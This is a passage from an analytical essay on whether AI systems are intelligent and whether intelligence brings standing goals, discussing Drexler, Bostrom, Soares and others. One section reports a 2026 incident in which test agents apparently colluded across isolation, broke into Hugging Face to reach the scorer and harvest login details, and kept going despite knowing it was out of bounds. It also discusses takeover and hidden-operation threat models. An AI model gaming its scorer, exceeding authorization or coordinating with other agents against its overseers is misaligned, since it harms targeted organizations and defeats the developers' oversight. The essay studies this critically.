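No experiment would settle some other disputes. The philosopher Daniel Story pointed out in a comment on Daily Nous that the four define general intelligence by the tasks that humans can do, then call it anthropocentric to require a body, although people use their bodies in some of those tasks. They could reply that moving a limb isn't a cognitive task, but then their definition depends on what "cognitive" covers. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes a similar shift from "general intelligence" to "AGI".

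The *Nature* critics also have trouble with definitions. They appeal to Legg and Hutter for the original, stricter standard, but they also object that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. Legg and Hutter's formula scores only behaviour, so anyone who accepts it can object that the tests were too narrow, but not that the process was wrong.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also on Daily Nous, uses a lookup table like Block's to argue that behaviour isn't enough. He says that knowing an answer came from an unaided human brain is proper evidence, just as a shopper who has heard about convincing wax fruit should stop trusting a quick look. He is right that the same score can mean different things for different test-takers, which was also Boring's reason for caution about animals. More varied tests would help to answer this objection about evidence. But Maudlin also says that no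 output, however good, would be enough for him to call a system intelligent. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the opposite view, held by the four, to functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on what a system does, not what it is made of.

Vannacci's standard is harder to accept. He would require behaviour that a system's known mechanism can't fully account for. Every machine does what its mechanism makes it do, so this standard, like Minsky's account of intelligence, would exclude any machine that we fully understood. If neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, people would fail it too. We also can't infer what a model learned in order to predict text from the fact that developers trained it to do so, any more than we can infer how people do algebra from the fact that evolution selects for offspring.

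A reader of Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) thinks comparisons between models and people should account for the resources each uses. He likens the claim that LLMs have human-level intelligence to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, noting that it travels like a bird, and announcing that flight has been achieved. Nobody disputes that models use far more data than a person. This counts heavily against them under Chollet's definition of intelligence, but is irrelevant if intelligence is defined by results.

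Whether intelligence requires goals is also partly a matter of definition. Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must form new goals as its situation changes, and the *Nature* critics count the lack of lasting goals against today's models. The four agree that the models do nothing unless prompted, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked, and see no reason to call an oracle unintelligent for that. A definition can't settle whether a machine could become much more capable and still wait for questions.

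## Does intelligence bring goals of its own?

People disagree about whether a very capable machine would behave like an oracle, answering hard questions and otherwise doing nothing. Some expect any sufficiently intelligent system to want things and to resist whoever gets in its way. Others think wanting comes from evolution, and that a machine could lack it however capable it became.

### Three senses of agency

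Both groups talk about "agency", a word that covers at least three things. One is *representing* a goal, which a system does when it can describe the goal or reason about it. A language model that writes a scene in which a general plots a coup represents the general's goal, and so does a historian writing about such a coup.

A system *pursues a given goal* when it acts to achieve what someone has asked for. Suppose a traveller tells a program to get her to Lisbon by Friday for under £200. If the airline cancels her flight and the program finds her a coach instead, it is pursuing her goal.

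A system *holds a standing goal* when it keeps working towards the same thing across different tasks, whether or not anyone asked it to. The travel program would have one if, after the trip, it kept looking for ways to stop her from switching to a rival program.

Changing the request is one way to tell a given goal from a standing one. If the traveller asks for Madrid instead of Lisbon, a program that only pursues given goals stops planning the Lisbon trip. A standing goal would remain after the change and might affect how the program handled both trips. The two kinds of goal are harder to tell apart when a request lasts for years. A program told to keep a company profitable would be pursuing a given goal, but it might treat any attempt to replace it as a threat to profits.

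Some definitions of intelligence already include goals. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals, so anything intelligent is an agent by definition, and we would learn nothing about machines by concluding that the intelligent ones have goals. Likewise, we can't calculate Yudkowsky's optimization power without first specifying the system's preferences.

In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler uses "intelligence" for capacities such as reasoning, creative synthesis and adapting to new situations. None of the capacities he lists requires a standing goal, so he can't use the list as evidence that intelligent systems lack such goals. His evidence has to come from how developers make AI systems.

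### What evolution selects and what training selects

*The Resource Frame*, Drexler's January 2026 revision of his essay *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, contrasts two ways of thinking about advanced AI. In the "creature frame", we expect a genuinely intelligent system to pursue its own goals, preserve itself and resist constraints, because every intelligent thing we had known did so. In the "resource frame", we treat AI as a pool of capabilities that people can shape, combine and direct.

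Drexler argues that evolution and AI development select for different things. Evolution selects among whole organisms. Those that failed to keep themselves alive left no descendants, so every mental capacity in an animal exists because it, or something genetically tied to it, helped the animal's ancestors to reproduce. AI developers select parameters that reduce errors on training tasks, designs that learn efficiently, and data that produces useful behaviour. None of this rewards a model for continuing to exist. Unlike an animal, which has to act to get food, a model can be stored on a disk for a year and work just as well afterwards.

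Training a program with rewards doesn't automatically give it goals of its own. The rewards adjust the program's parameters, and the program doesn't collect them as an animal collects food. Drexler argues that learning to win a game doesn't teach a system to want to play often, or at all. A chess program, for example, does nothing to stop someone from tipping over the board.

He compares AI with domestic animals, which people bred to be useful and pleasing. Dairy cattle produce far more milk than their wild ancestors and depend on people to manage them. On this comparison, the main danger is that AI systems will become very good at giving people what they appear to want. Social media companies have already done harm by selecting whatever keeps users looking at the screen. Such selection could also favour persistence indirectly, because a company is more likely to keep a model that its customers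 can't bear to lose.

A gap in the argument is that selected creatures don't necessarily want what the selection process favours. Evolution selected people for having descendants, yet people want good meals and admiring friends, and they invented contraception. So even if developers never trained a model to preserve itself, we can't infer that it has no drive to do so. Drexler accepts that models can behave in self-preserving ways, for instance after training in which they act on an environment. He calls this "contingent agency", because it depends on conditions that developers can change. His claim is narrower than his original title suggests, and in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* he admits that the title "drops important qualifiers".

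He also admits that models can pick up goal-directed behaviour from human writing. The people who wrote the training text wanted to stay alive, gain power and carry out long plans, and a model that learns to predict their words learns these patterns. Drexler thinks such patterns are easier to change than an animal's drives because they depend on context. This is plausible, since a few words in a prompt can change the character a model plays. But even a model with no lasting ambition could empty a real bank account if it had access to one while briefly imitating an ambitious fraudster.

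In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry makes a similar argument about the word "goal". He argues that an evolved creature's goals are drives it can't give up, which come with a sense of self and an urge to survive, while a digital system's goals are narrow targets that depend on context. He says a chatbot only appears to deceive, because its future doesn't depend on whether anyone believes it, though he concedes that the appearance can be worrying enough.

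Boudry also discusses a dispute between Séb Krier of Google and the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about the future of AI. Krier objected that one of the group's scenarios assumes capabilities "must arrive packaged as a unitary entity with drives of its own". The group replied that people inside AI companies talk about models' motivations because it helps them predict what the models will do. By that standard, which is close to Sutton's, the travel program has a goal while it looks for a coach. The reply doesn't address Krier's doubt, which was about standing goals.

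### Any goal, or none

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. A brilliant machine could devote itself to curing malaria or to making paper clips, and we couldn't count on its intelligence to make it see that making paper clips isn't worthwhile.

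Drexler cites the book when he calls intelligence and goals "orthogonal dimensions", and he adds that a system can be highly intelligent with no autonomous goals. This second claim goes further than Bostrom's thesis, because even if an intelligent system's goals can vary, it doesn't follow that the system can have none.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, and his colleagues want to build an intelligent system that has no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict but not act. It would produce theories to account for data and answer questions with probabilities. People could use it for research or to estimate how likely another AI system's plan is to cause harm. They could also use it to help design more capable AI, which Bengio and his colleagues consider especially dangerous to do with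 agents.

Even a system that only predicts could learn to influence the world. Suppose someone asks it whether a bank will fail this month, and the published answer "yes" makes customers withdraw their money. The forecast comes true because people read it, and training that rewards accurate forecasts could encourage more self-fulfilling ones. Bengio and his colleagues suggest a training objective that doesn't depend on interaction with the real world. They also suggest asking only counterfactual questions, such as whether the bank would fail if nobody saw the answer.

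If the design worked, it would show that high intelligence doesn't require standing goals, but it wouldn't stop anyone from adding them. A programmer could write a loop that asks the predictor which action would bring in the most money, carries out that action, reports what happened and asks again. The predictor would still have no goal, but the predictor and the loop together would pursue money as long as the loop ran.

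### Long tasks and obstacles

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues that being good at long tasks and wanting things are more or less the same thing. The real world is too large and surprising for anyone to plan everything in advance, so a system that finishes a long project must notice when something has gone wrong, find a way around it and get back on course.

Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose a project takes 500 steps, with a 1% chance of a serious problem at each one. A system that just follows its original plan will finish less than 1% of the time, while one that gets around 99 problems out of 100 will finish about 95% of the time.

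Soares says a system wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings about that outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. He makes no claim about feelings. Borrowing an example from Yudkowsky, he says nobody thinks a blender wants to blend apples. But if a blender spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, we might start to talk about its goals.

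Soares adds that the system may not steer towards the outcome its developers trained it for, and gives evolution and birth control as an example. Worse, if the developers then try to shut it down, the attempt is one more obstacle for it to overcome.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that Soares was using "want" in two ways. A system could give good advice on getting X, revise it as problems come up, and give equally good advice on getting Y when asked. Its user controls what it "wants" by changing the question, whereas arguments about dangerous AI depend on our being unable to do that. Christiano's distinction is sound, because Soares's argument shows only that long tasks require determined pursuit of *some* goal, which may come entirely from the user.

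A system with no standing goal can still be dangerous, though, if it pursues a user's goal and treats every limit as a difficulty to overcome. Suppose the traveller's bank refuses to pay for the ticket to Lisbon. A program that has learned to get round every difficulty might pay with somebody else's card. The cancelled flight and the refused payment both obstruct the trip, but the program has to learn to find a way round the cancellation and to respect the refusal, just as it has to respect an order to stop.

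### Why people build agents

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that people would build agents even if tools that only answer questions were safer. One of his reasons is that agents learn better, because they can choose what to look at next. Suppose an engineer wants to find the heaviest load that a type of bar can hold, and there are 1,024 possible answers. A program that chooses each test can halve the possibilities every time and finish in 10 tests, while one given randomly chosen loads would need about 1,500 tests on average to be certain.

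The other reason is that agents sell better. Suppose a warehouse makes 200 stocking decisions a day, and a program needs one second for each. The program finishes in under four minutes if it can act on its own, but the work takes nearly 17 hours if a manager spends five minutes approving each decision.

Neither advantage requires standing goals. The engineer's program picks its tests to answer the engineer's question, and a warehouse manager would not want a program with plans of its own. But buyers have good reason to want systems that handle longer tasks with fewer human checks, and Soares's argument applies to those systems.

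The market has largely developed as Gwern expected. *Agents without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) mentions that Google introduced its Gemini 2.0 model in 2024 for a "new agentic era" and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was promoting agents as virtual employees. By July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents at once in a single set of tests, many for several days.

Drexler thinks we can keep most of the speed by dividing work as large organizations do. Some AI systems would draw up competing plans, and people would choose among them with advice from other systems, so a person would approve one plan instead of 200 steps. Other systems would carry out tasks within limits on their authority and budget, and still others would monitor the results. This seems workable, since people have used much the same arrangement to send spacecraft to the Moon. But a company in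 a hurry could still save time by skipping the review.

### What most goals have in common

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems with very different goals would share certain drives. Bostrom later developed the idea under the name instrumental convergence. Suppose one machine's final goal is to prove theorems and another's is to plant trees. Both will achieve more if nobody switches them off and they have more money and computers. Both also have a reason to protect their goals, because a tree-planting machine reprogrammed to prove theorems would stop planting trees.

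The argument applies only to systems that pursue final goals. *The Resource Frame* points out that many writers drop this condition and apply the conclusion to anything sufficiently intelligent. A system that represents goals without pursuing them doesn't meet the condition. A historian, for example, can explain why a usurper needed an army without trying to raise one. Even when the condition holds, the argument shows only that power would be useful to a system, which doesn't establish that the benefits of seeking it would outweigh the drawbacks. For example, a machine that also cared about obeying its owner might leave the money alone.

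It also matters whether the goal has an end. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler agrees that a system with persistent, unbounded goals would favour gathering resources and preserving itself. But he claims that bounded tasks "don't engender convergent instrumental goals", since finishing a job on time and within budget means using fewer resources. A machine that has to plant as many trees as possible can always use more money, while one that has to plant 50 by Friday needs only 50 saplings and a spade. Being switched off before Friday could still stop the second machine from finishing, so a bounded task weakens the argument for convergent instrumental goals without removing it.

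### Does one safe design win the argument?

Drexler thinks his opponents have more to prove than he does, because they must show that dangerous autonomous agency emerges in *all* sufficiently capable AI, while he only has to show that some designs avoid it. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he calls the argument that all intelligent machines *must* share human motives "handwaving".

This works as an argument about what is possible, because a single capable system without standing goals disproves the claim that intelligence by itself brings them. Models that answer questions and then stop are good counterexamples at their own level of ability. They don't show what much more capable systems would be like, and Drexler's comparison with organizations doesn't quite show it either, because organizations consist of people who already have goals.

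A capable system that isn't a dangerous agent proves that such systems are possible, but not that people will build only that kind. Someone who fears dangerous agents doesn't have to claim that every capable system will become one. It is enough that somebody is likely to build one and that others may fail to contain it. Gwern's argument is about this likelihood.

Drexler's partial answer is that safe systems could be as capable as dangerous ones and help control them. But whether they would succeed depends on how many systems there are of each kind, what access they have and which act first, and showing that a safe design exists doesn't settle any of these.

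### The Hugging Face incident

The best evidence so far about what capable agents pursue comes from a July 2026 attack in which AI agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing the agents on cybersecurity tasks, some of which were impossible to solve in the required way. It meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in the break-in. Two staff members of METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later examined the records at OpenAI's offices.

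Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, conclude that the agents seemed mainly to want to know how the test was scored, so that they could pass tasks they couldn't do properly. The investigators had an AI system read the records of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time and tag the motives they expressed. Most agents expressed several, including these:

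| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the AI system had to assign each agent one main motive, it tagged about 60 of the 100 as trying to understand the scorer and about 30 as looking for solutions or earlier attempts. The investigators didn't have time to check the tags carefully. A model's written reasoning may also leave out some of what caused its behaviour.

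The finding mostly supports the middle sense of agency, pursuing a given goal. The agents' goal came from OpenAI, which had given them a test to pass, but they pursued it far beyond anything OpenAI had authorized. They often recognized that the attack was out of bounds. One reasoned that it should continue anyway because its task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. Soares's argument would lead us to expect agents to treat rules as obstacles in this way.

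Omohundro and Bostrom also get some support, since two-thirds of the agents were interested in infrastructure or login details, which are useful for almost any goal. This counts against Drexler's claim about bounded tasks, because each agent had one task and a limited budget. He could fairly reply that his proposal also requires bounding an agent's authority, and that these agents could reach much more than they needed. But safety would then depend on those limits holding, because these agents had a motive to get past them.

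The agents' attitude to their own survival doesn't fit the creature frame. Some gave up their chance of passing so that others could learn from the attempt. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes Andrew Hall, a researcher at Anthropic, who was struck by this "rational sacrifice". An animal with a built-in drive to survive would presumably have been harder to persuade to make that sacrifice. Instrumental convergence can explain at least some cases, because it treats survival only as a means to a goal. Several of the agents believed they had already spoiled their chances, so carrying on was worth little to them.

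Helping other agents is the nearest thing in the records to a goal that nobody assigned. Many agents shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks. A researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to cooperate in certain cases, which may explain this. The agents may also have copied the behaviour from human text. Either way, Drexler could call it contingent, because OpenAI could change the training.

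One agent near the end of its run passed its notes to a new agent with the same task, and the new agent went on to organize hundreds of others. Drexler says that knowledge can persist across many copies of a system without any persistent individual. In this case the pursuit of a goal also persisted, without any single agent having to pursue it for long.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected to find the agents stealing answers. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating known six months earlier. She fears that another jump in scale, cooperation and ambition could lead agents to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Such an operation would probably involve a standing goal, or at least an assigned goal that nobody could withdraw.

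We can't tell from the July records whether the agents had such a goal, because a large share of them stopped at the same moment, probably when something external shut them down. A more informative test would be to tell agents halfway through that they had passed. If they stopped, they had only been pursuing the task, but if they kept gathering login details, they had a goal beyond it.

Knowing where the behaviour came from would also help. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to find out whether partictraining runs reinforced such misbehaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. If changing the training reliably removed the behaviour, Drexler's term "contingent" would be right. If the behaviour kept coming back under different kinds of training, his opponents would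 have a much stronger case.

### Agency without intelligence

The philosopher Luciano Floridi describes AI as agency without intelligence, because machines now complete tasks successfully without understanding anything about them. A robot lawnmower steers around the flower beds and cuts the grass without knowing what a garden is, and Floridi would say that a language model is a far more versatile example of the same thing.

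Floridi and Drexler disagree less than they seem to. For Floridi, agency requires little more than responding to the surroundings and adapting to get a result, and Drexler agrees that AI systems do this. Floridi uses "intelligence" to mean something like understanding, while Drexler uses it to mean the ability to solve hard problems. They disagree about whether solving a problem without understanding it counts as intelligent. The Hugging Face agents found weaknesses in a company's defences, so anyone who denies that they were intelligent needs a definition that requires more than performance.

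Unlike most of these writers, Timaite and Castelle argue that agency is a social relation rather than a property of a system. In this relation, people treat something as an agent and hold it accountable, so whether it counts as an agent can vary with the observer. In one study they cite, some people who talked to a chatbot later described it as an agent and others didn't. Some languages also mark agency in their grammar, so a speaker may have to use one form of "the boy" when he throws a rock and another when he falls.

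They therefore think that talk of AI's "increasing agency" makes no sense, and quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn: "agency is not a quantity that can be measured". They also warn that such talk suits AI companies, which could blame an "agent" for what their product did.

The warning is a good one. OpenAI launched the tests and ran the systems that failed to keep the agents apart, and calling the agents a swarm with its own motives doesn't make the company less responsible. But the break-in at Hugging Face happened whether or not anyone considers the software an agent. Researchers can likewise measure how long a system works without help, how often it gets around an obstacle, and whether it drops a goal when the user changes the request. A court would have to settle who is accountable for the damage, but an engineer would need those measurements to decide what the next system may connect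 to.

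## Mistaken inferences drawn from the word "intelligence"

An engineer can measure what a system does without calling it intelligent, but most people hear about AI in ordinary words. We learned the word "intelligence" by talking about other people, and we carry over what it suggests about them when we apply it to machines. This leads people to assume that an intelligent machine must have motives like ours. The word also encourages five mistakes about how capable machines are or could become.

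### Intelligence as book learning

Many people picture an intelligent person as a socially awkward professor or chess champion. If intelligence means that sort of cleverness, a highly intelligent machine sounds fairly harmless, because money, weapons and charm seem to matter more in the world.

In his 2007 essay *The Power of Intelligence*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, Yudkowsky answered several people who reasoned this way. They said that professional success takes more than intelligence, that intelligence is no match for a gun, and that an AI would have nowhere to get money. He replied that charisma, guns and money all come from the brain too. Early humans had no claws, armour or venom, and their fingers were too weak to break a tree, but their descendants were intelligent enough to invent guns and money.

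Yudkowsky made the argument more carefully in a chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In a draft of the chapter (Yudkowsky, 2006), he accepts that a professor with an IQ of 160 may be poor while a chief executive with an IQ of 120 is a billionaire, and that enthusiasm and social skill also help people succeed. But he argues that these are abilities of the brain too, and that a chimpanzee's brain isn't capable of running a company. An AI that surpassed people in this broad sense could be better than us at persuasion and long-term strategy as well as mathematics.

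Films encourage a narrow picture of intelligence. *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses the supposedly brilliant AI in *Avengers: Age of Ultron*. The AI tries to wipe out humanity by lifting a city into the sky on rockets and dropping it. In December 2024, Yudkowsky and Soares asked GPT-4o whether the villain had more effective options, and it promptly listed many.

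Critics think Yudkowsky's side makes the opposite mistake. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), accuses people who fear AI of treating intelligence as a "miraculous elixir" that can solve any problem. He thinks intelligence is a collection of separate devices, each with knowledge of one kind of problem, and that gaining knowledge means testing explanations against the world, which takes time. He quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who points out that an AI that had designed a faster chip would still need a factory, energy and imported materials to make the chip.

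The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across many domains, until somebody asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, admits that on this definition Stalin would be the most intelligent person ever. He thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to make people work together. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, although having many people like him helped Britain build an empire.

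Patel's examples show that an individual's power doesn't always match their intelligence. Yudkowsky's argument is about our whole species, so both can be right. Authority can also depend partly on ability. Stalin, a cobbler's son, had to acquire his authority, and political skill helped him do it. Pinker underrates this kind of ability when he writes that, without human cooperation, an AGI would remain "an impotent brain in a vat". A persuasive system might obtain cooperation, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so without its cooperation.

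Chess illustrates that intelligence can make up for a lack of resources only up to a point. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the champion Magnus Carlsen could give most players a rook and still win. But he couldn't win with only his king, because a lone king can't give checkmate. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, another page on the book's website, they accept that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power. So a broadly intelligent machine might be good at persuading people and making money, but its power would also depend on what it started with and what others let it do.

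### From the village idiot to Einstein

The least and most intelligent people we meet seem very far apart. If they mark the two ends of the scale, a machine that has only just matched the least intelligent person still has nearly the whole scale left to cover, and we can expect plenty of warning before it overtakes the most intelligent.

In his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky drew a different scale of intelligence, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein close together near the left end of a line that continued far to the right. The two men's brains have the same parts, and he thinks a chimpanzee couldn't tell which man was the genius. When he showed the diagram at a 2006 conference, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky also mentions academics who seem to space a mouse, a chimpanzee,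 an average person and a professor evenly, with Einstein above them all.

IQ tests can't settle this because they measure only how people differ from one another. Yudkowsky compares *g*, the general factor in human test scores, to "millimeter height differences among a species of giants".

If people occupy only a small part of the range of intelligence, a machine might pass from dull to brilliant very quickly. Suppose the distance from a mouse to Einstein is 100 units and people occupy the last 5. A machine that starts at the mouse's level and climbs 5 units a year would take 19 years to match the dullest person and only one more to match Einstein.

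AI Impacts (2020), a research project on the future of AI, collected evidence on how long machines have actually taken to cross the human range:

| Task | Range | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | beginner to better than any human | about 49 years |
| Go | beginner to better than any human | more than 30 years |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | beginner to high professional | about 21 years |
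| Classifying photographs | untrained person to trained person | 3 years |

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) measures the crossing from 1957, when a program played at a rating of about 800, roughly a beginner's level, to 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902, higher than any human rating up to 2020. Programs gained about 43 points a year over that period. The best program then gained another 656 points by July 2020, or about 47 a year, so computers improved at about the same rate within the human range as beyond it.

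The early figures are rough. The 1957 rating comes from a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who doesn't appear to have given a source. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies partly on informed guesses, because early Go programs rarely played in tournaments. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (AI Impacts, 2020) counts from the game's release in 1998. But an error of a few years would hardly matter when the crossings took decades.

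These histories are evidence against AI crossing the human range quickly, at least in games. Two brains with almost the same design can perform very differently, just as two cars of the same model can if one has a blocked fuel line. A defender of Yudkowsky could reply that chess beginners differ from champions mainly in practice, and that the range of skill would be narrower among people who had all trained equally hard. That is a good objection to using chess to compare the village idiot with Einstein, but we can't tell from AI Impacts' figures how much narrower the range would be.

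Yudkowsky was right that the scale continues well beyond the best people. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% in games between them, counting a draw as half a win. The best program of 2020 was rated 3558, which is 676 points above Carlsen's record. If ratings for people and programs are comparable, Carlsen at his peak would have been expected to score about 2% against it.

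Machines can also cross this range much faster than they did in chess. The best score on the ARC-AGI-3 games rose within six months from under 1% to above OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester, though that estimate covers a different set of the games. So a machine that performs a task like a dull person may need months or decades to perform it like a brilliant one, and we can't tell which from how far apart the two people seem to us.

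### Human level as a single point

"Human-level intelligence" sounds like a point on a scale. People infer that machines will be worse than us until they reach it, equal to us when they do, and better than us after that. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that Bostrom described a sequence like this in *Superintelligence*. He has a machine first reach approximate parity with a human baseline, then with all of humanity combined, and later go far beyond both.

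Even in games, there was no single day when machines reached human level. By AI Impacts' dates, they overtook the best human players at chess in 2006 and at Go in 2017. Recent language models are more general but still uneven. GPT-5, for example, has wide knowledge but a poor memory for anything new. Before calling a machine human-level, we would have to decide which humans to compare it with and how many abilities it must have.

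The definition of AGI matters to a business agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI. As Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) describes, Microsoft invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019 to support work on AGI, which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". Under terms revised on 28 October 2025, Microsoft would keep special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, and it gained rights through 2032 to models made after that point. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration.

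The panel of experts would have to interpret "most". Suppose a system outperforms people in jobs that account for 55% of all wages but only 40% of working hours. Those jobs would count as most of the valuable work only if the panel measured work by wages rather than hours. The panel would also have to decide whether a system that does the work better but needs a person to check it every afternoon is "highly autonomous", as the charter requires.

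The clause can still be sensible, because contracts need dates. The law similarly sets adulthood at a particular birthday, even though a teenager's judgement doesn't suddenly change that day. A panel could set a threshold that both companies accept. But it would be a mistake to assume that the machine had changed on the day the panel voted, or that an investor, a regulator and a school should all use the same threshold.

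If we wait for a machine that resembles us, we could also overlook one that doesn't. The philosopher Susan Schneider uses the term "savant systems" for AI that far exceeds people in some areas and falls well below them in others. She says chatbots would have to be "dumbed down" to match an ordinary person's pattern of abilities. *Taboo "human-level intelligence"* argues that an AI doesn't have to be a great composer or art historian to be dangerous. The essay adds that the phrase may lead people to think the danger begins when machines become conscious, because all humans are conscious.

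The phrase "human-level" is clearer when it refers to a single task. One commenter on the essay describes programs for the board game Diplomacy as human-level because they beat many players but not the best. Similarly, we could say that a program translates contracts as well as the median professional translator did in 2025. That statement gives the task, the comparison group and the date, and leaves open how well the program does anything else.

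### Hard for people, hard for machines

Because we admire people who do difficult things, we tend to assume that the same things will be difficult for a machine. By that reasoning, machines should learn to clear a table long before they can play good chess.

The roboticist Moravec observed in the 1980s that the reverse was closer to the truth. Computers could already do well at draughts and intelligence tests, but nobody could give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. He explained this contrast, now called Moravec's paradox, by arguing that perception and movement had been evolving for hundreds of millions of years, and abstract thought for far less time.

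The other half of the explanation, according to Yudkowsky, is that our brains are badly suited to abstract thought. He thinks people evolved to hunt deer and argue over who gets the meat, and he compares Einstein's success at physics to building the fastest car ever made out of jelly.

Pinker applied the same idea to work in 2018, when he wrote that driving a car was an easier engineering problem than unloading a dishwasher. As he would have expected, driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, while robots that can reliably handle dishes are still uncommon. In February 2026, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel also gave manual dexterity and reliably interpreting everyday scenes as examples of things that most people do effortlessly and AI systems struggle with. Their passing remark isn't a test result, but it suggests that the paradox still holds for physical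 skills.

Moravec's paradox holds less well for perception and language. In 2015 a vision program beat estimated human performance at classifying objects, and language models write fluent English, which children pick up without lessons. AI Impacts' figures don't fit a simple reversal of what people find easy and hard either. Computers needed 49 years to cross the human range in chess, but only 3 to go from an untrained person's level to a trained person's at classifying photographs. But those figures leave out the decades before computers reached even the untrained level, and much of Moravec's point was about how hard it was to get that far.

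How hard a task is for today's systems probably depends a great deal on what data developers can train them on. The internet contains enormous amounts of text but very few recordings of what a hand feels when it picks up a wet glass. If this lack of data is the main obstacle, machines could improve quickly at housework once somebody collects it, however long hands took to evolve.

People also make the reverse inference, that a machine that fails at something easy can't be good at anything hard. Researchers have caused image classifiers to mislabel pictures by making changes too small for people to see. Some AI researchers took this as proof that the classifiers had never learned the concepts. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that the classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the pictures that people don't notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these mistakes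 to optical illusions, which fool nearly everyone without showing that people lack general intelligence.

A hospital would still be right to refuse to use a classifier that anyone could fool with an invisible change. The failure is evidence of that weakness, but somebody has to test the program on other tasks to find out what else it can or can't do, because how hard people find a task doesn't reliably predict how well the program will do it.

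### If a machine can do it

The word "intelligence" also suggests something mysterious that a mere mechanism couldn't have. So when a machine succeeds at a task, people often conclude that the task never needed intelligence. Researchers call this the AI effect. McCarthy reportedly complained that as soon as something works, no one calls it AI any more.

Hofstadter has argued that people keep redrawing the border of "real intelligence" so that humans stay on the right side of it. The standard example is chess, which people treated for decades as a proxy for thinking. According to Scientific American, chess suddenly mattered less to discussions of intelligence after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Programs went on to beat the best Go players, and GPT-4 scored in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam. When GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025, the result barely made the news.

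It is circular to conclude that a task doesn't need intelligence only because a machine did it. Someone who always reasons this way will never judge a machine intelligent, whatever it does.

But changing a test can also be an honest response to learning what it measured. A person who plays chess at championship level can also hold a conversation and find her way to city hall, while Deep Blue could do neither. Its victory showed that a computer could play at that level by searching through huge numbers of positions. That was a good reason to stop using chess as a test of *general* intelligence, but not to say that playing chess well takes no intelligence.

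In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan accepts that AI can pass the bar exam but points out that lawyers don't spend all day answering bar exam questions. His objection is about construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what its users think it measures. The exam works tolerably well for people because a graduate who passes it can usually read a client's letter and notice what is missing. A program that passes may not be able to do that.

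One way to tell an honest revision from an excuse is to check whether the critic objected before the machine succeeded. French published his objection to Turing's game 35 years before GPT-4.5 passed, so nobody can accuse him of inventing the objection to protect human pride. It also helps if critics make a prediction that could fail. The ARC-AGI-3 designers made one about move counts, and it failed.

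A second check is whether most people would pass the new test. Scientific American jokes that machines now have to solve doctoral-level mathematics, write prizewinning fiction and make fortunes on the stock market, "because, of course, that's what it means to be human". Those requirements would be reasonable for testing a claim that a machine is better than everyone at everything, but not a claim that it is as intelligent as an ordinary adult.

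The article opens with a friend of its writer, who says that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike or even superhuman. They probably would have, because everything they had met that could write a fluent essay also had the other abilities of fluent writers, and they would have assumed that AI had them too. People today have had more chances to see where these systems fail. They can give GPT-4 full credit for answering the bar exam questions without assuming it can do a junior lawyer's job. A law firm that wants to know whether a model can do that job can test it on a week of a junior lawyer's files.

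## What the name "artificial intelligence" does to listeners

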